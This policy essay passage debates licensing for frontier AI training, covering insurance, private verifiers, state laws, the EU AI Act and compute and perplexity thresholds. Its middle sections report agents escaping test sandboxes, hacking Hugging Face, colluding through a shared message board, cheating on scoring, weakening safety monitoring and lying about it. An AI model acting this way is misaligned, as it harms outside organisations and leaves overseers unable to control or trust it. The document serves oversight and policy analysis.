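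But the emergency team started with four part-time workers, and the international network around it took until about 2005 to develop. The Foundation concedes that nobody has that long this time. Its argument also depends on the first accidents being small enough to learn from. The Morris worm and the Hugging Face attack both were, but the next one may not be.

Commentators also disagree about what the attack showed about defence. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, thinks it tested the hope that friendly AI will stop rogue AI, and that the hope "came up short". But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. Hugging Face turned to Chinese models instead. This supports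 Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about taking tools away from defenders. It is weaker evidence against controls on development, because the limits applied to released models, and tighter security around the test might have prevented the attack.

Some sceptics of regulation accept this distinction. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, normally prefers to apply existing laws industry by industry, but regards rules on the security of training as the least controversial of the current proposals. Lorica would also require companies to watch for unauthorised activity by agents and to report serious incidents. A government could impose all these duties without requiring developers to get permission first.

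### How an insurer becomes an inspector

An insurer charges a customer the average loss it expects, plus its costs and profit. Suppose a boiler explosion costs $500,000. The expected annual loss per boiler is $300 at the British rate of the 1860s, about 6 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, and $100 at the rate for boilers inspected by an insurer, about 2 per 10,000. If inspection accounts for the whole difference, the insurer saves money as long as inspecting each boiler costs less than $200 a year.

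The insurer can also refuse cover to an owner who turns the inspector away or ignores the inspector's advice. That owner must then make the repairs, find another insurer or bear the risk alone. If the law or the owner's bank requires insurance, the owner may have to shut the boiler down, much as they would after losing a licence.

This works because insurers can learn from thousands of similar boilers. If explosions are independent, an insurer with 10,000 inspected boilers can expect a year with seven or more explosions less than once every 200 years. Even in such a year, the claims would total only a few million dollars.

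Frontier AI has no such record. Few companies train the models, and a flaw in one model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An insurer that put its chance at 1 in 1,000 a year would need about $1 billion in annual premiums to cover the expected loss, while one that put it at 1 in 100,000 would need $10 million, and neither could pay the claim. Lorica finds compulsory insurance an interesting idea but doubts that the market could work until someone can price risks with so little history. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI disasters have no record like that of car crashes, which also counts against relying on insurers.

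For insurance to prevent harm, someone must also be liable for it, because an insurer has a reason to prevent only the losses its customer would otherwise have to pay. Lorica notes that when an AI application causes harm, it may be hard to tell a fault in the model from a mistake by the business using it. Even where the fault is clear, a developer cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets.

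Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, owners of nuclear reactors bought $60 million of private insurance, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped liability at the total. Today the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a large accident at any one of them, which gives each a financial interest in the others' safety. AI developers could form a similar pool. But premiums would still not reflect losses above the cap, and reactor owners need federal licences as well as insurance.

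Insurers might start by covering smaller AI losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and collect data from the claims. In 2025, though, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Data on small losses would also help only if large losses had the same causes. A leak can be a sign of a crack that will burst a boiler, but a chatbot's wrong answers about refunds reveal little about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

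### Licensed private verifiers

A government can also give private inspectors legal authority without waiting for insurers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and one that let its customers fall below the standard could lose its licence.

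SB 813, a Californian bill of 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would have a defence against some lawsuits. Google favours an industry-backed body under federal oversight to verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* describes outside audits under government oversight as a way for officials to check companies' claims without hiring many more staff.

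American manufacturers of pressure vessels already hire private inspection agencies, and many European ones use notified bodies. The main weakness of private inspection is that inspectors may not want to offend a paying customer. Lorica cites the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and many bad investments got top grades. Steamboat inspectors who collected a fee from each owner had a similar incentive until the federal government began paying them in 1852.

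Lorica would prefer verifiers modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers helped to establish in the 1890s to test electrical equipment. These insurers lost money when unsafe wiring started fires, so they had a reason to want strict tests. AI verifiers could have a similar incentive if insurers hired them, or if the government assigned them to developers and paid them from a common fund. If developers could choose the most lenient verifier, the government would have to supervise the market closely, and would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to save it from acquiring.

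### Standards that developers set for themselves

AI companies' own safety frameworks work a little like NIH's containment levels. A company names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore applied stricter security and filters before release, without a government order.

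A company can also change its promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Even strict standards depend on managers listening to their safety staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI paused some training in September, but only after a model had exploited a network fault to reach the internet.

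### The White House review

The US government tried to add voluntary outside checks in 2026. The administration announced agreements on 5 May under which several leading developers would give CAISI access to models before release, according to the consulting firm EY. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump then cancelled the signing of a broader order because he did not want to endanger America's lead. He signed a revised version on 2 June, asking for a month of early access instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

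The order required officials to design secret tests of models' hacking abilities and to use them to decide which models the review would cover. It also barred the use of the framework as authority for a compulsory licence. Officials finished the framework by August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unpublished even though it was not classified. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

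The review also leaves out models with public weights, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption helps small companies and researchers who rely on free models, but it also covers the releases that nobody can reverse, for which a month of testing beforehand would be most valuable.

In practice, companies may have little choice about cooperating. In June the Commerce Department reportedly used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its strongest models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of one of its models to a few trusted partners, and officials had to approve each partner's access. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, describes the result as a soft compliance system, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees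 a threat to national security. Five Democratic senators asked for the standards behind such decisions. An official who can block a model under unpublished criteria has some of a licensing authority's power, but companies lack the clear conditions and rights of appeal that a licensing statute could provide.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

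1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them.

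The Accord covers training, so it goes further than regulating use. But it creates no new legal duties, and the auditors report to the company's own board. A boiler inspector can withhold a stamp and NIH can cut off grants, but nobody has a similar power if the committee ignores a warning. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves.

The people involved disagree about whether the Accord is enough. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei signed but called it only "a start". The text allows that its measures might eventually become law. Manchester's boiler owners began voluntary inspections in the 1850s because they feared that Parliament would otherwise act. Trump's preference for self-policing makes a similar threat less credible, although companies must now also consider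 what the new Congress might pass and what a later president might sign.

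## Does the danger arise before release, and does current law reach it?

The White House Accord leaves companies to police themselves. How much that matters depends on whether advanced AI does serious harm before release, and on how far existing law already deals with such harm. For years, both sides of the licensing debate argued about this mostly from predictions. They got some evidence in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

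### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on how well they could find and exploit software flaws, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. The agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details found online to enter Hugging Face's live systems, where they ran their own commands and copied four private collections of code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services.

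OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

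OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and had the right to remove confidential details. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", so their totals are estimates. But the basic facts are well established, because the investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failure.

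OpenAI had two months of warnings. During training runs in May, agents left each other notes on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service and shut the service down. It fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

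### Incidents at other stages

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Monitoring worked better this time. An alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the run and paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months.

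Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs of its models and disclosed three escapes. Qianlong reports that all three happened while an outside partner was testing the models on an improperly isolated network. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Models have also misbehaved while a developer's own staff were using them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on one task for a long time. OpenAI suspended access to the model after it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two more cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing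 so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

| Case | Stage | Rule that would have applied most directly | Would a check at release have come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised internet access, May | Training | Conditions on training runs | No |
| Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Conditions on tests | No; OpenAI never intended to release the main model |
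| Anthropic's three escapes | Evaluation by an outside partner | Conditions on tests that also bind the partner | Only for a model that was already on sale |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal deployment | Conditions on internal use | No |
| Contact with a chatbot, September | Training | Conditions on training runs | No |
| Weakened monitoring, October | Probably internal deployment | Conditions on internal use | Only if the agents used a released model |

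Another case is harder to classify as arising before or after release. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI was still training or testing the model, a rule on release would have been irrelevant. If the agent was doing a job for a customer, ordinary rules on the use of AI might have been enough.

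A training licence would have applied to the unreleased models in the table. It would have helped only if its conditions also covered how the company ran agents during training, tests and internal use. Even then, a regulator might have approved the September run, because OpenAI itself believed the safety case that turned out to be wrong.

### Whether the fault lay in training or in running the agents

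Opponents of licensing can accept these facts and still argue that the harm came from running agents with tools, weak supervision and a way onto the internet, not from adjusting the model's weights. On this view, a government could regulate how companies run agents at any stage without regulating the decision to train a model. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this view. It concludes that the safeguards on the company's commercial products, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

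But it is hard to separate running agents from training them. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. For an agent, those tasks can involve real software and networks. The May and September incidents both happened during training, so a rule on running agents would have to apply inside training runs to cover them. Such a rule would regulate development, though a company might not need permission to begin.

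Training probably also influenced what the agents did. OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. During some of that training, agents had access to the unauthorised message board, which may have taught the model to look for one. Nobody has tested this by training a similar model without that access. In Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, accounts for only about 5% of the activity. That difference is consistent with an effect of training, but it could partly reflect how many agents ran on each model, which the investigators do not report.

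Unreleased models may also be more dangerous to run than released ones because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, their safety training may be unfinished. In August the company said it had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model at that level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it, so OpenAI accepts in its own policy that a model can be dangerous before release.

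The incidents are strong evidence that AI can harm outsiders before release. They are weaker evidence that the harm will be severe, because the agents stole data and disrupted systems but caused no known deaths. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, and thinks it might be the last such warning. The incidents also do not prove that only a licence could have prevented them, since OpenAI might have avoided the July attack by stopping its tests when the first alerts came in.

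### Stolen weights

Theft is a better argument for controls before release, because a rule on running agents does not protect a model in storage. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere.

Most of the evidence concerns how easily someone could steal model weights, not how often anyone has. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. They thought no company could yet withstand a determined effort by one of the most capable states. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company built its models.

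The agents in the July incidents took login details, code and data. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The weights may still have been out of reach, since a company can store them separately. But a human thief with similar tools would at least have got past several of the company's defences. OpenAI locked down the weights of the models involved within days.

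Rules on release would not prevent this kind of theft, but a security standard could. A government could enforce such a standard without licensing each training run, much as it sets security rules for banks without approving every loan. The argument for a licence is that a company should have to prove its security before it trains a model that others would want to steal.

### What the state laws require

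California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

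SB 53 therefore reaches well into development, but it lets each company set most of its own safety standards. No official has to approve a training run, a test or a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules but may be too late if they wait. California therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and collects information that could support stricter laws later. The report adds that the state still needs better ways to check companies' claims and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

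The Hugging Face attack exposes a gap in the reporting rules. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", usually within 15 days of discovery:

1. Someone obtains or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises, which generally means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
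3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Since nobody was hurt, only the fourth could plausibly apply. Agents worked on ways to falsify records of their actions. But Greenblatt adds that deceiving people rarely seemed to be their goal, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report.

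A report might not have prevented the attack. If OpenAI's discovery of 5 July had counted as a critical incident, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under that deadline the state would have received the report by 8 July, the day the agents began reaching the internet, but someone would still have had to read it and persuade OpenAI to stop.

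The Carnegie report names Illinois as another state with a framework similar to California's. None of the three states requires a licence. Their laws require companies to plan for danger during development, and make officials better able to respond after something goes wrong.

### Europe's exemption for research

The EU's AI Act contains stronger duties, but it is less clear when they begin. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to a European Commission text reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. The duties began in 2025, but the Commission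 could not investigate or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, 2026), about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The notice can be due before training ends, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply, so the duty amounts to registration.

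Article 2(8) makes it difficult to apply the Act before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, quotes its provision that the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. OpenAI was testing its prototype, the main model in the attack, and did not plan to sell it, so on a plain reading the exemptions cover it.

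Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues for a narrower reading, in which the exemption for development ends once a company starts using a model internally, and only purely scientific use is exempt after that. The law would then cover an unreleased model that wrote software for OpenAI's commercial products, but not one still being tested. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market.

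The rules are also stricter for a model that a company eventually sells. Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before it goes on sale. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, developers should continue development only if they judge those risks acceptable. This resembles licensing, except that the company itself decides whether to proceed. The Act may therefore offer the least protection from models that a company never intends to release. GPT-5.6 Sol might give the Commission a firmer basis for action, since it took part in the attack and is also a commercial product.

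The EU AI Act's exemption for development does not cover testing "in real-world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, warns that the boundary between laboratory research and real deployment is blurred. The Commission could argue that a test stops being laboratory research when agents enter another company's systems. The developer could reply that "real-world conditions" refers to planned trials, not escapes.

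### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission was already discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic when its new powers took effect. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that in September the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to several leading developers, which it did not name. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but officials found them insufficient. The Commission asked about security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape, and about outside evaluation and monitoring. Some lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covered the tests.

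On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission says only that it is still studying the companies' replies.

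If the Commission's broader reading prevails, European law already regulates testing, and supporters of licensing would have to explain why developers also need permission. If the lawyers are right, Europe can act against a company for selling a dangerous model but perhaps not for losing control of one in its own laboratory. Lawmakers could fix that by narrowing the exemption instead of introducing a licence.

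### What better incident data would show

Public lists of incidents cannot show which stage is the most dangerous. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, but a company chooses what to look for and what to disclose. It may also watch its own tests more closely than its customers' work. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without the number of runs that went well.

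Anthropic's review is more useful because it includes the total number of runs. Three escapes in 141,000 runs is about 2 per 100,000. If the escapes were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 0.4 and 6 per 100,000. But they had a common cause, a badly isolated network, so the uncertainty is greater. The Hugging Face attack has the same problem on a larger scale, and counting it as 700 incidents would be misleading because the agents were working together.

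A good incident register would record the stage at which each incident occurred, the number of similar runs, the harm to outsiders, which safeguards were on, and how long the developer took to notice. It would include near misses, because serious harm is still rare. METR has asked companies to log incidents and trace the causes of the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

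Different patterns in the data would support different rules:

| Pattern | Rule it would support |
|---|---|
| Most serious harm follows release, even per run | Approval at release, or rules on use |
| Most serious harm comes from tests with poor isolation or monitoring | Standards for testing, with inspections |
| Unreleased models often cause harm while staff use them for ordinary work | Approval before internal deployment |
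| Some models cause serious harm during training or tests even when good safeguards are on | Permission before training |

Experiments could help to separate these explanations. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI recreated some of the situations with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Outside researchers could repeat this with the July tests. If ordinary safeguards reliably stopped the same models, that would favour rules on how companies run agents, but if the models kept getting out, the case for deciding beforehand whether to train them would be much stronger.

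Neither method would reveal much about theft, because a company may never find out that someone has copied its weights.

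## Can a regulator say in advance what safe development requires?

An official needs a standard for granting or refusing a licence, and the older regimes offer three kinds. Pressure vessel inspectors have a design rule, which lets them calculate from a drawing the pressure at which the wall should fail. Nobody could make a similar calculation for a new microbe in 1976, so NIH wrote containment rules, which limit what can leave the laboratory. Nuclear regulators, especially in Britain, ask the operator for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the plant is safe, and look for flaws in it. AI science can support some of these standards much better than others.

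### Predicting a model from its plan

AI developers do have formulas that predict something about a model before they train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, published "scaling laws" for language models with several colleagues. A common form is:

*L* = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it was not trained on. *C* is the training compute, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Developers estimate *a* and *b* from small training runs, then forecast the loss of a large one. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above *L*<sub>0</sub>.

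A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text, from which a regulator can infer little about any one ability, whereas the vessel formula predicts the failure that the inspector worries about. Suppose that one token in a million in the test text concerns ways to attack software, and that a new model lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. It would give the right token a probability of about 37% instead of less than 1%, but this huge improvement would lower the average loss by only 0.000004.

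A model's abilities tend to improve together, so a lower loss suggests a more capable model overall. Researchers can also forecast the average score on dozens of tests more accurately than the score on any one of them. But a regulator would want to know about particular abilities, such as breaking out of a test environment. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss falls a little more, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

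A regulator could still demand a large safety margin, as the French did with boilers. It might let each training run be only slightly larger than the last one that turned out to be safe. But a boilermaker sets the margin as a fraction of a known breaking strength, and nobody knows how much compute would produce a model its developer could not control. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with the same compute.

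### How a compute threshold ages

Compute thresholds are meant to decide who needs a licence, not whether a plan is safe. Their weakness is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

The research group Epoch AI compares the abilities of frontier models with the compute used to train them to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. Suppose software efficiency improves sixfold a year and a dangerous ability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to produce today.

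| Time | Operations needed for the same ability | Would a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No |

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would start to miss such models almost immediately, and one of 10<sup>25</sup> would start to miss them after about 15 months. The real rate is uncertain and may not be the same for every developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some new methods help a lot in very large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. A small developer might therefore catch up more slowly than the table implies.

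Recent evidence suggests that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is already too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

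Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

David Sacks thinks a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts the leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times higher, and fears that compliance costs would give rich laboratories an advantage over small ones. In October he had warned that a draft bill using this threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure weakens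 the claim about leading models, at least for Anthropic, but the worry about start-ups is reasonable, because more companies will be able to afford 10<sup>25</sup> operations as chips get cheaper. The threshold can therefore cover a growing number of ordinary companies while missing more of the models it was written for. An exemption for small developers, like the one in Anthropic's June framework, deals with only the first problem.

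### What SB 1047 would have covered

The threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have aged especially badly. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down.

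In 2024, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the price of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall from about $155 million to $31 million by 2029. A developer would then have to buy about 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to meet the bill's $100 million cost test. The bill's effective threshold would have tripled while the compute needed for a given ability was shrinking. A state agency could have lowered the operations threshold from 2027, but the cost test would have stayed.

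An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold. The clause would have kept the law up to date, but developers would have had to judge a model's performance before training it, and legislators dropped the clause. Newsom objected in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous.

SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed a year later, kept SB 1047's compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state officials decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the attack out. The law's definitions of a critical incident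 might have excluded it anyway, since nobody was hurt. SB 1047 could have missed the attack too, because it had the same compute threshold.

### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring the model instead of the effort that goes into it. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use perplexity in shared safety standards.

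A model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki expects the next big changes at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

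Developers would agree on a lower limit for perplexity and promise not to train a model below it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then set the next limit. A regulator could write the same limit into a training licence. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit takes account of better algorithms in the first stage of training, and developers can use scaling laws to forecast perplexity from the training plan.

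The main objection is that perplexity measures only that first stage, called pretraining. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which happens afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

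Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved over time about 52% as fast as the best ones (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore halve the pace of progress at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models. The estimate could also overstate the effect of a cap, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

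Kaplan raises that possibility as an objection. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and give them time to find better ways of training models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. For example, a company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would never reach any limit, even though it might be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones, and it could be hard to tell a trick from an honest change of method.

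Even honest measurements are hard to compare. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 1 in 16. If its software treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the software splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is 4, although the model predicts the text equally well. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a common limit than they are. An auditor could fix this by measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts.

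Perplexity also depends on confidence, so a less accurate model can have a lower, and so better, perplexity. Suppose two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 51%, so it is right every time and has a perplexity of 1.96. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% in nine cases out of ten and 40% in the tenth, so it is right only 90% of the time but has a perplexity of 1.11. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for the type of network behind most language models. If such a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity.

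Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, but they worry that companies would keep discovering better methods that they couldn't use at full scale under the limit. Thieves could take these unused discoveries, and companies could advance very quickly once the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, which is much more intrusive because an inspector would have to judge what scientists may study.

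### Testing for the dangerous ability

The most direct legal test would be whether a model can do the dangerous thing. A regulator cannot use this test to decide whether training should start, because there is no model to test yet. The regulator could use it later to decide whether training of a half-trained model may continue or whether staff may begin to use the model.

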